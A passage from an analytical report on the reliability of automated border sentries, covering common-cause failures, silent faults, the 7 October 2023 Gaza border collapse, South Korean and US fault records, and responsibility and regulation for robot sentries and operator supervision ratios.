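| Power | A substation trips, and backup batteries of the same age run down together | Every screen for that stretch goes dark |
| Network | Someone cuts a cable, or a radio mast falls | Pictures freeze or vanish, though the cameras still work |
| Control room | Fire, evacuation or attack | There may be no operator left to notice |
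| Software | A faulty update reaches every camera on the same night | Perhaps nothing, because the pictures look normal and no alarms come |
| Weather | Fog, snow or frost affects every sensor of one type | Poor pictures, with a flood of alarms or hardly any |
| An enemy | Someone deliberately disables one of the parts above | Any of these, at the worst possible time |

Cold weather can make many sensors fail at once. On the US border with Canada, some automated sensors aren't built for the cold, and agents can't get data from them while the ground is frozen, according to FedScoop's *CBP ramps up surveillance tech without much-needed IT personnel, GAO says*. Buying more sensors of the same type would not help, because they would fail in the same conditions. The article is based on *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works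 for the US Congress. The audit also found a shortage of the specialists who watch the video from the camera towers, which can leave many working towers unwatched.

Software is the easiest of these risks to reduce. An owner can install an update on a tenth of the cameras, test them by having someone walk up to the fence in front of them, and wait a week before updating the rest.

When armed sentries lose their network, guns that need an operator's approval can't fire, but guns that fire unless an operator vetoes the shot would all keep firing, with nobody able to stop them. Guns of the second kind need a rule that disarms them when the link is lost.

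### Why a second sentry helps less than expected

Suppose two sentries watch the same ground and each is out of action 5 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out at once 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or about 22 hours a year.

Suppose that a tenth of each sentry's failures come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause disables both for a tenth of 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, of the time. The other failures, 4.5 per cent for each sentry, overlap by chance for 0.045 × 0.045, or 0.2 per cent, of the time. The total is about 0.7 per cent, or 62 hours a year, nearly three times the first answer.

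For *n* sentries on the same ground, let *q* be the share of time each is out and *β* (beta) the share of failures with a common cause:

*share of time that all are out* ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*

| Sentries on the same ground | All out, independent failures | All out, a tenth with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 hours a year | 438 hours a year |
| 2 | 22 hours | 62 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour | 45 hours |
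| 4 | 3 minutes | 44 hours |

Adding more sentries after the second hardly helps, because they don't remove the shared cause. Halving *β* with only two sentries brings the total down to 42 hours, slightly better than buying a third. A separate battery for each sentry or a second cable along another route might be enough to halve it. So might replacing the second camera with a radar, since fog affects radar little. The figure of a tenth is only an example, and an owner can't estimate the real one without recording the cause of every fault.

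An owner can't tell from average uptime how often sentries will fail together. In a line of 20 that each work 95 per cent of the time, one is out on average, whatever the causes. If the failures are independent, five or more are out together for about 23 hours a year. If a tenth of each sentry's downtime comes from failures that hit the entire line, all 20 are out together for about 44 hours a year. An attacker might also be able to cause such an outage instead of waiting for one.

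### Silent failure

Neither a dead camera nor a working camera pointed at an empty field raises an alarm. Engineers call a fault that gives no sign a silent failure. In October 2024, about 150 of the 500 cameras in a major US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) surveillance system were out of order, and the agency did not know when they had stopped working, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Pappas, a Democratic congressman.

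A fault that nobody notices until the next test lasts, on average, half the time between tests. A sensor that fails silently once every two years and is tested every 30 days is dead for an average of 15 days per failure, or about 2 per cent of the time. Daily tests would cut that to 0.07 per cent. Repair time adds to both figures.

A heartbeat signal shortens the delay much further. Each sentry sends a short message at fixed intervals, and the control room raises a fault alarm when the messages stop. If a camera sends one every ten seconds and the alarm sounds after three in a row are missing, the operator learns of the fault in about half a minute. Waiting for three avoids most false fault alarms. Twenty cameras on a radio link that randomly loses one message in 100 would cause about 1,700 false alarms a day if every missing message triggered one, but one every six days if it took three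 in a row. Real radio links lose messages in bursts, so false alarms under the three-message rule would be more frequent than this.

A heartbeat shows only that the part sending it has power and a connection. A camera still sends heartbeats when mud covers its lens or a storm has turned it towards the sky. A self-test can catch such faults. The software might check every few minutes that a particular gatepost is in the picture and in focus. Another test might switch on a small heater near the fence for a few seconds at random times and raise a fault alarm if the thermal camera's software doesn't report it. This second test covers everything from the lens to the alarm, whereas the staff at Y-12 checked only whether equipment sent a signal. It doesn't prove that the software can recognise a person, so somebody still has to walk up to the fence from time to time.

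Frequent false alarms incidentally show that a sentry system is still working. At a South Korean outpost with 320 false alarms a day, an operator could expect about 13 an hour, and if they arrived at random, an hour without any would almost certainly mean a fault. If better software cut them by 92 per cent, a silent hour would occur about a third of the time and would no longer indicate a fault. An owner who buys sensors with fewer false alarms therefore has a greater need for self-tests and regular status signals, known as heartbeats.

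The computer that monitors the heartbeat signals can also fail, and then it sends no fault alarms. A second computer, in another building and with its own power supply, can check for regular messages from the first and telephone a duty officer if the messages stop.

### Fault records from South Korea and the United States

The surveillance system at South Korea's general outposts had 2,749 malfunctions and errors from September 2015 to August 2020, or about 1.5 a day, according to Yang. The defence ministry had promoted it as perfect and able to defend the front even with fewer troops.

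The total is a poor measure of how well the border was covered, because it does not separate a loose plug from a dead control system or show how long each fault lasted. The average number of faults open at once is the number of new faults per day multiplied by the days each takes to repair. At 1.5 new faults a day, two-day repairs would leave only three faults open along the entire front, while two-week repairs would leave 21. The total also doesn't show whether faults happened together. A storm that caused 40 in one night would add nearly as much to it as four ordinary weeks.

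In the United States, slow repairs seem to have been a large part of the trouble. CBP's Border Patrol uses the camera towers on the Mexican border, but the Federal Aviation Administration maintains them, and TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures* attributes delays to this division of responsibility. If each camera ran for two years between faults, repairs would have to take about ten months for 30 per cent of the cameras to be out at once. If repairs took two weeks, only 2 per cent would be out. The cameras stand far apart and most don't share a cable, but they shared a repair service, which can be a common cause of outages.

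Three Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives put the outages much higher than 30 per cent. Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) wrote to the homeland security secretary that more than 66 per cent of the cameras in an upgrade programme were inoperable and that several towers had been out of service for over a year. They relied on unnamed sources, and their letter, written three weeks before a presidential election, attacks the administration's whole border policy. They acknowledged that their figure differed from the one in the press, and the two figures may cover different sets of cameras. Even the lower figure is bad for a system meant to watch continuously.

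CBP officials had also foreseen the outages. The GAO noted in February 2023 that they expected shortfalls of up to 36 per cent by 2025.

CBP officials say that availability has improved since February 2025 because of more spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment on the older towers. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* reports this without a percentage, so outsiders can't tell whether 5 or 25 per cent of the towers are still out. The assessment gives the number of towers as 803 in one place and 830 in another, and CBP plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034. Officials also said that keeping the towers running will cost more than they currently plan to spend. In April 2026, FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reported that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test" and would soon face another. Such tests can't show how many towers will still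 work after several summers in the desert.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego into people who walked undetected through areas that modern towers were monitoring and died nearby. Some bodies lay unnoticed for weeks or months. The journalists counted more than 1,050 deaths near almost 600 towers and reported broken towers, software that failed to detect people and agents who did not respond to alerts. A death near a tower doesn't prove that the tower was broken at the time, and some of these deaths may have happened before the 2025 repairs. The cases do show that people missed at a border may need rescue.

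### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Israel's defence of the Gaza border relied on cameras, radar and surveillance balloons that supplied pictures to rooms like the one at Nahal Oz. The lookouts there identified and reported intruders, and could fire the remotely operated guns on the fence. Troops, tanks and aircraft had to deal with anyone who got through.

Israel National News, citing an army inquiry, reported that only three of the area's five surveillance balloons were working before the attack began. Hamas began its assault at 6:29 a.m. with thousands of rockets and 57 drones, and about 5,500 attackers crossed the barrier through 114 breaches, according to JNS's *Internal IDF probe*. Israeli planners had expected a ground attack at no more than eight points, but DW puts the number of attack routes at over 60.

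Sources disagree about how much damage the drones did. Israel National News, citing findings published by Channel 12, reported that drones disabled the army's observation systems. *How the Israeli Air Force was caught completely off guard by Hamas* (Ilnai, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said that Hamas's attack drones targeted the defences along the fence but did no significant damage. Both could be right, because Ilnai's source meant drones that crash into their targets, while Channel 12 meant drones in general. According to Ynet, a panel that later reviewed the army's inquiries rated the one on drones and paragliders as partial or lacking in conclusions. Attackers certainly disabled many cameras and guns, but nobody seems to have published a count of what each method destroyed.

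At Nahal Oz, the lookouts detected the attack almost at once. According to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an account of the army's inquiry into the fall of the base, a lookout reported the first group at 6:31, before it had breached the fence. Two colleagues reported breaches at 6:33 and 6:38, and at 6:42 their platoon commander gave all forces a full description of enemy and Israeli positions. Attackers were firing at the base's buildings by 7:08. The army had prepared the lookouts' room for rockets and mortars but had never treated it as a place soldiers might have to defend. Around noon the attackers set the room on fire. They killed 53 soldiers at the base that day, 16 of them lookouts, and kidnapped others.

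That room was a common cause in itself, because its loss ended observation, remote fire and reporting in that sector all at once.

Few troops stood behind the barrier. Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers that Saturday, about half its weekday strength, and about 90 of them were armed. One sentry guarded the perimeter, and the standby squad for the whole base was a commander and three soldiers. Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said* puts the whole Gaza Division at a little more than 700 soldiers. That is 12 for each kilometre of the 59-kilometre barrier, including those asleep, and the attackers outnumbered them about eight to one.

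### Did reliance on technology cause the failure?

Commanders near Nahal Oz knew within two minutes that people were crossing the fence, but they didn't have enough soldiers ready to respond. The first reinforcements from special units reached the base only at 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the attack began. Even if the remote guns had held the attackers at the fence for an hour, which is probably longer than a few turrets could have held off thousands of people, the base would still have had to wait six more hours. This suggests that equipment failure was not the main cause of the disaster, which is popularly blamed on Israel trusting cameras, sensors and remote guns to do the work of soldiers.

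Intelligence failures explain more. The military had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. Ynet reports at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war. Lookouts' reports of unusual movements near the border also reached the division's command, which did not interpret the movements as preparations for an attack. Better cameras would have shown the same movements more clearly but would not have corrected that misinterpretation.

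During the night, senior commanders discussed a possible raid but decided to raise readiness without moving tanks or aircraft, to avoid provoking a response. They did not pass the signs on to the border battalions because they wanted to protect intelligence sources. According to JNS, an army review concluded that earlier alerts would have let the air force and navy respond faster.

The shortage of soldiers had causes separate from the cameras. Some years before the attack, the army had begun sending about half the combat troops home at weekends, assuming that attacks would come on weekdays. According to JNS, the army also treated Nahal Oz as a rear base amid financial constraints, although it stood half a mile from the border.

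However, technology does partly explain the collapse. Confidence in an expensive barrier may have made thin staffing look safe to the people who approved it, and concentrating cameras, guns and lookouts in a few exposed rooms made the collapse faster. Losing observation probably also added to the confusion afterwards, when the air force's control centre believed for two hours that it was dealing with a limited number of infiltrations. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* lists weaknesses in defensive infrastructure and early-warning systems alongside those in intelligence and the army's operational concepts. On this evidence, the army would still probably have suffered a much smaller defeat with the same equipment and twice as many alert troops.

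This account rests largely on the army's investigations of itself. Ynet's *Inside IDF’s secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures* reports that investigators had orders not to recommend action against individuals, and that the army has released no written versions of the investigations beyond a few battle charts. The review panel judged the inquiry into the defence concept along the Gaza border thorough and reliable, but rated the one on the night before the attack unfit to learn from. The evidence about staffing and deployment therefore deserves more trust than the account of who decided what that night.

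### What a fallback force needs

A fallback force is a group of people who can take over when the machines or the control room fail. It has to be close enough to arrive in time. An intruder takes about 12 minutes to walk a kilometre from the fence. If warning the force takes two minutes and getting into vehicles takes five, five minutes are left for driving. At 40 kilometres an hour the force can cover 3.3 kilometres in that time, so if it is based in the middle of its stretch, it can protect 6.7 kilometres of fence. A border as long as Gaza's would need nine such forces.

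Nine groups could deal with crossings at eight points, as Israeli planners had expected, if the points were well spread out, but not with crossings at 60. Attackers in vehicles would also leave them far less time. The same calculation applies to the reserve South Korea plans behind its own thinned-out line.

Soldiers who are near but unprepared may not help much. The army had never practised responding to an attack on Nahal Oz itself. When two tank crews there finally got into their tanks, they killed several attackers at the base, then drove on towards the border because they had been trained to reach the fence as quickly as possible. The alert phrase that went out at 6:29 had once been an order to take up defensive positions in case a ground assault followed the shelling. By 2023 soldiers understood it mainly as a rocket warning, and some waited in a shelter in their sleepwear. Aircraft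 crews also followed plans for a different attack. Ilnai recounts that fighter jets spent much of the day bombing tunnels near the fence that Hamas wasn't using.

A useful drill therefore has to include a system failure. A supervisor can switch off the control room's screens without notice, send a few people across the fence and time how long the reserve takes to find them. The reserve must manage without the operator's pictures because it will be needed most when there are none. The Times of Israel's *Failure and slaughter* reports that residents of Kibbutz Be'eri fought almost alone for the first seven hours, and that the army did not have accurate information about events there until the afternoon.

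The warning also has to travel by a channel that doesn't fail with the rest of the system. If the control room calls the reserve over the same network that carries the camera pictures, one cut cable stops both. A separate radio solves that problem, but if the control room itself is lost, nobody is left to make the call. To cover that case, the reserve can expect a call every ten minutes and set out if one doesn't come. Like a heartbeat signal from a machine, this can cause false alarms, because a forgotten call sends soldiers out for nothing.

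Finally, the reserve should not share a building with the people it is meant to replace. At Nahal Oz, the lookouts and the soldiers who should have defended them were in the same base, and the attack tied down both. Commercial sites have a milder version of this problem. A guard company may promise 20 customers that a patrol car will come if their robots fail, but have only one car in the district. One car is enough when the robots fail at a single site, but when a power cut stops them at all 20 on the same evening, 19 customers have to wait.

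## Who answers when a robot sentry fails

After a failure, investigators can usually see from the control room's log which button the operator pressed. It is harder to find out who assigned her so many robots and what that person knew at the time. A hypothetical case shows that many people may share the responsibility.

One operator supervises twelve robots guarding a fuel depot. On a calm night each robot raises six alarms an hour, and she needs about 30 seconds to judge each alarm, so the alarms take up 36 minutes of every hour. One night the wind doubles the alarms to 144 an hour, or 72 minutes of work. After half an hour, she has one alarm open and eleven waiting, and she starts spending only ten seconds on each.

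The case has two versions. In the company version, a private company owns the depot and the robots are unarmed. The clip the operator has open shows a stooping man with bolt cutters. She mistakes him for a deer and dismisses the alarm, and the man starts a fire that burns a night worker. In the army version, the depot is in a war zone and the robots carry guns that fire only with the operator's approval. The clip shows a man holding something long. She approves the shot, and the gun kills a farmer who was holding a spade.

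### What each person knew and could control

People usually blame someone for an outcome to the extent that that person could have foreseen and prevented it. The table applies this to the depot. In the table, "manager" also stands for the army commander.

| Person | What they knew | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Eleven alarms were waiting, and she had twice told the manager that windy nights were too much for her | How long she looked at each clip, and whether she approved fire |
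| Manager who set the ratio | Her complaints, and the warning in the manual that wind doubles the alarms | The number of robots per operator, and whether to call in a second operator |
| Buyer who chose the robots | The acceptance trial had lasted one calm week | The length of the trial and the terms of the contract |
| Manufacturer | The software was weaker on people who stoop | The training pictures, the screen design and the warnings in the manual |

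The operator had few good options. Reviewing all eleven alarms would have taken five and a half minutes at 30 seconds per clip, or just under two minutes at ten seconds per clip. Any of them might have been the intruder, so hurrying was a reasonable risk in the company version. It is much harder to defend in the army version, because she could have withheld approval when she wasn't sure what the man was holding.

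The manager could have prevented the queue by having two operators share the alarms. They would have been busy 60 per cent of the time even in the wind, and alarms would have waited 17 seconds on average. A second operator on call for windy nights would have cost far less than one around the clock. The manager knew about both the wind and her complaints, so he deserves most of the blame in the company version. If she had never complained and the manual had not mentioned wind, much of his blame would pass to the manufacturer.

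The buyer and the manufacturer made their mistakes months earlier, without knowing how many robots the manager would assign to one person. That is no excuse if the manufacturer promised in its sales brochure that one operator could handle twelve.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly take the blame for what a sufficiently autonomous machine does. Andreas Matthias (2004) gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

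1. A person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if he can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns can come to follow rules that no person wrote.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does, and the machine can't take responsibility in their place.

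Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. His premise was that an army may fight only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes, and he argued that no one can when an autonomous weapon does the killing. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, and an autonomous weapon makes choices that they did not program. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

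This argument doesn't apply to the depot's gun, because the operator approved the shot. It would apply if the gun chose its own targets, though less strongly, because the software in robot sentries is typically trained before delivery and doesn't keep learning after deployment. Matthias's third premise still has some force, since nobody can tell in advance how a trained network will classify a particular farmer.

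The usual reply is that people need to foresee only the kind of mistake, not the individual victim. If a manufacturer tests its software on 1,000 farmers and it mistakes 20 of them for soldiers, the manufacturer can expect about 20 such mistakes among the next 1,000. A commander who knows this and switches the gun to automatic fire has accepted that risk on the farmers' behalf. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) also rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

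Sparrow considered comparing the commander of an autonomous weapon to an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells may go astray. He answered that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. This answer seems weak for a sentry gun, because the commander decides where the gun stands, when it operates and whether it may fire without approval, and can leave it switched off.

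In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the crucial moral question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly. The guns at the depot keep soldiers away from the fence but expose farmers to a new danger. A commander can therefore accept full responsibility and still treat the farmers unfairly.

Even if the reply succeeds, blame is still hard to assign when several people contributed to a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. At the depot, four people each made a decision that would have done little harm if the others had been more careful, so each can truthfully call their own part small. An owner can reduce this problem by naming one person in advance who must approve the supervision ratio in writing, with the alarm figures attached.

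### The moral crumple zone and Goseong

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a different danger, that the wrong person gets blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At the depot, the company could truthfully say that an employee had dismissed a valid alarm, and still keep the ratio at twelve.

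Elish drew the idea from selected accidents, so we can't tell from them how often it happens. South Korea's response to the swimmer who came ashore near Goseong in February 2021 is a useful test, because the authorities published their explanation and the punishments.

A week after the event, the Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed the soldiers on duty, much as Elish's idea predicts. The punishments followed nine days later and extended much higher up the chain of command. The table combines The Korea Times' *Two-star Army general relieved of command after North Korean man's border crossing* (2021) with the fuller list in Yang's *Why Has the Disciplinary Severity for 'Swimming Defection' Changed*.

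| Who | Ministry's reason | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of the 22nd Infantry Division | Poor coastal security and neglect of the drains | Lost his command and went before a disciplinary committee |
| A brigade commander, the current and former battalion commanders, and the head of a joint operations office | The same | Went before the disciplinary committee |
| 18 others, reportedly including one enlisted soldier | The response to the intrusion, or the drains | Ground Operations Command to decide |
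| Commander of the 8th Corps | Overall command responsibility | Written warning |

The operators did not take the blame alone, so the simplest form of the crumple-zone idea does not fit this case. Commanders were punished in earlier cases too. After a defection in 2012, the division, regiment and battalion commanders all lost their posts. Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment* reports that the military dismissed the Marine division's commander after the Ganghwa crossing of 2020.

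A weaker form of the idea fits better, because the blame reached only the people who ran the system, not those who had designed it or decided how many people it needed. The 22nd Division, whose sector was unusually long, had only three brigades and no reserve brigade, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times* points out. The ministry had good grounds to blame the division commander for the drains, since he could order his soldiers to inspect them, but he presumably could not give himself another brigade or a better alarm system. None of the ministry's published reasons concerned staffing levels or the purchase of the equipment.

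The ministry nevertheless treated both as problems. According to Yang, it later promised the division better surveillance equipment, a reorganisation and more troops, and postponed the disbandment of the 8th Corps. Yang's *Three Reasons Why the Eastern Front Could Be Breached Again* reports that in January 2022, after another crossing, there were still calls for more troops or surveillance systems for the same stretch of land and coast. Asia Economy's *Division Commander Faces Suspension* mentions a later case in which the division's commander would have been its eighth to face discipline. Some of those cases had nothing to do with the fence, but changing the commander evidently did not solve the division's problems.

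Critics asked why the corps commander received only a warning, when his predecessor had lost his post in 2019 after a North Korean boat reached Samcheok port. A ministry official replied that the earlier commander had known of negligence in the division's operations and had left a thermal device switched off by day because he thought infiltration unlikely. The ministry thus judged each commander by what he had known and controlled. To apply the same standard to the division's oversized sector, it would have had to examine decisions made above the corps.

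In August 2026 South Korea relieved another corps commander, this time on the western front. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that inquiries had looked at the near shootdown of an American drone and at a policy that left frontline weapons unloaded. The ministry gave no detailed reason for relieving him. If the policy was the reason, a senior officer answered for a standing decision and not only for his soldiers' mistakes on one night.

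### What meaningful human control requires of a supervision ratio

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The term has no agreed definition. Under most definitions, a person has such control over a use of force if she understands what the weapon will do, has enough information and time to judge that particular use, and can prevent or stop it.

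In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that also cover people who are not watching the screen. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, so that it stops, for example, when the man at the fence is a farmer. "Tracing" means at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the outcome. At the depot, the manager might meet the tracing condition because he knew how the wind affected the alarms, even though the operator had too little time.

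Time is the part that a supervision ratio can guarantee or destroy. Let *u* be the share of each hour that the operator may spend on alarms, *a* the number of alarms each robot raises in an hour and *t* the seconds she needs to judge one properly:

*most robots per operator* = 3,600 × *u* / (*a* × *t*)

If *u* is 0.7, the tentative limit from the experiment with missile operators, and *t* is 30 seconds, she can supervise 14 robots on a calm night but only 7 on a windy one. The manager's 12 met the requirement on most nights but not on the windy night in question. Preserving control therefore requires fewer robots per operator when alarms increase, which means adding operators or taking robots out of service.

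Decisions about force need more time than this average. If the operator spends four minutes checking a second camera and challenging the man with the spade, nearly ten more alarms will arrive in windy weather, and she will feel pressure to finish quickly. The army could remove that pressure by having someone else take over her other eleven robots as soon as she starts considering whether to shoot.

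Time alone is not enough, however. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. The depot's operator would have needed to know that the software performed poorly on stooping people, and to have permission to refuse fire without justifying herself to a commander each time.

An earlier negotiating text at the UN talks on autonomous weapons treated weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" as operating without proper human involvement. That sentence would have applied to a gun whose operator approves every alarm as soon as it appears. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported the sentence as a way to close loopholes, but it is missing from the draft of December 2025.

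### Rules for armed sentries

Neither that draft nor the main American and EU rules limit how many robot sentries one person may supervise. Aviation regulators do set such limits for drones, but only for flight safety. Percepto, for example, has permission to fly 30 drones with one pilot.

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without Congress's approval. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

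The directive exempts some weapons from this review, and two of the exemptions matter for guard posts:

- Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt, provided they have no mode designed to work autonomously. The depot's guns would qualify. A gun with an automatic mode that the buyer has merely locked would not.
- Autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop are exempt if they defend a staffed installation against sudden or overwhelming attacks by "materiel targets", such as missiles or drones.

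A gun that automatically fires at people therefore needs the senior review even at a fixed site with an operator watching, though the directive doesn't ban it. A remote post with no soldiers inside might not count as a staffed installation. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't specify how many weapons one operator may supervise.

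The laws of war apply whatever the level of automation. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Even so, nobody at the depot may be guilty of a crime, because deliberately attacking a civilian is a war crime but honestly mistaking him for a combatant usually isn't. The state can still be responsible if its forces failed to take feasible precautions. A ratio that left ten seconds to identify a man would be good evidence of such a failure.

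Governments have been negotiating more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, would have had states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It suggests limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. It also recommends that states reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of these provisions limits how many guns one operator may supervise.

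The experts adopted a final text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) welcomed it as proof that countries can still agree on a sensitive subject. The experts agreed on a description of the weapons and conditions for their use, but not on whether the eventual rules will be binding.

The description covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without human intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the word "capable" makes the description very broad, because a sensor could count as part of a weapon merely because it can supply one with data. This breadth has some advantages for sentries. The description would apparently cover a turret such as the Super aEgis II because it has an automatic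 mode, even if every customer has set it to require approval. It might also cover a fence camera that passes its detections to an automatic gun.

The wording on control also changed, from "human judgment and control" in drafts to "control and human judgment" in the final text, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026) ("After ten years of delay, 30 hours of cramming: the threshold for AI weapons has dropped"), an OhmyNews article by a campaigner who attended. Egypt objected that with control first, a state might claim to comply by fitting a safety device. The United States wanted the new order, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Ireland and Norway got a sentence added that says people must use judgement to decide what measures the laws of war require and then carry out those measures, however they exercise control. A lawyer could argue that a workable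 ratio of supervisors to robots is one of those measures.

Turkey interprets the references to control and judgement more narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. A government that takes this view could treat limits set before an operation as sufficient and leave the operator little to do.

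The review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. The member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one country can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The treaty process will therefore create no enforceable duty for sentry guns before 2028, and may not create one then.

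In a working paper for the experts' final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Of the proposals, this one would affect sentries most. It would outlaw a gun that fires automatically at intruders, but not the depot's guns, because an operator approves each shot. Armies would then have a reason to describe more of their guns as human-approved, and the time available for each approval would matter even more.

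### European rules for unarmed sentries

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the army version of the case. The Act does cover the company's depot, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These include identifying people at a distance by their faces and authorities' use of systems to detect people in border control, but probably not software that only reports "a person" at a warehouse fence.

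Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that gave one person more alarms than she could check would arguably break that duty, but the Act sets no limit on the number of alarms per person.

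Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule in its treatment of remote biometric identification. If the depot's cameras matched a face against a list of known thieves, the company could not act on the match until at least two competent people had separately confirmed it, so one operator on duty would not be enough. The rule does not limit how many machines each person may supervise. EU or national law can also waive it for police and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

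None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, including biometric identification and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by separate EU safety laws.

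Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is due to apply earlier, from 20 January 2027. It will cover unarmed patrol robots that drive themselves, but not weapons or machines built specially for the military or police. Where relevant, such a robot must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the robot's movement and a warning of any danger that requires her to intervene. The robot must not operate unless this function is active.

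These requirements address collisions like the one with the toddler in Palo Alto, not missed intruders. They also apply to each robot separately, so twelve robots could all comply even if they sent warnings to the same supervisor at the same moment.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers compensation for injuries caused by defective products, explicitly including software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume a defect.

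The burned night worker might lose against the manufacturer, because the robot raised an alarm. The worker's lawyers would have to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, perhaps because the screen showed the real alarm beneath eleven alerts about the same rattling fence. If they succeeded, the operator's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the worker. The depot company could not use the directive to recover its lost fuel, since the directive covers injuries and private property but not property used only for business. Claims over the manager's ratio would depend on national law and the contracts.

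### The records that investigators need

Investigators could reconstruct only part of the depot case from the logs that many control rooms keep, and an incomplete log favours people whose actions it leaves out. A log of only alarms and button presses will show that the operator dismissed a real alarm after ten seconds. To judge the manager as well, investigators need several other records from the same moment.

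| Record | What to save | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Time, robot, software version and score | Whether the machine detected the man |
| Image shown | The clip exactly as it appeared, with its size and label | What the operator could have seen |
| Queue | Every waiting alarm and its order | How much pressure she was under |
| Response time | When she opened and closed the alarm, and her answer | How long she looked, compared with her usual time |
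| Ratio at that moment | The robots assigned to her and the staff on duty | Whether the site was keeping to its own plan |
| Settings | Threshold, approval or veto, and who last changed them | Whether someone had altered her role |

The image the operator saw may differ from the stored recording. A man could look like a deer in a small, compressed clip, while investigators see a man because they have a large monitor and already know he was there. They can correct for this by mixing the operator's clip with ordinary deer clips and showing each one to other operators for ten seconds. If half of those operators also dismiss it, carelessness is a poor explanation for the mistake.

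Investigators have to work out the ratio of robots to operators from login records, because the roster may list two operators when one has gone to unblock a robot. They also need the manager's messages, the acceptance trial and the manual, because the alarm log doesn't record whether the operator had complained or the manufacturer had warned about wind. All the machines need synchronised clocks. In January 2022, South Korean soldiers checked the wrong footage because a server's clock was wrong.

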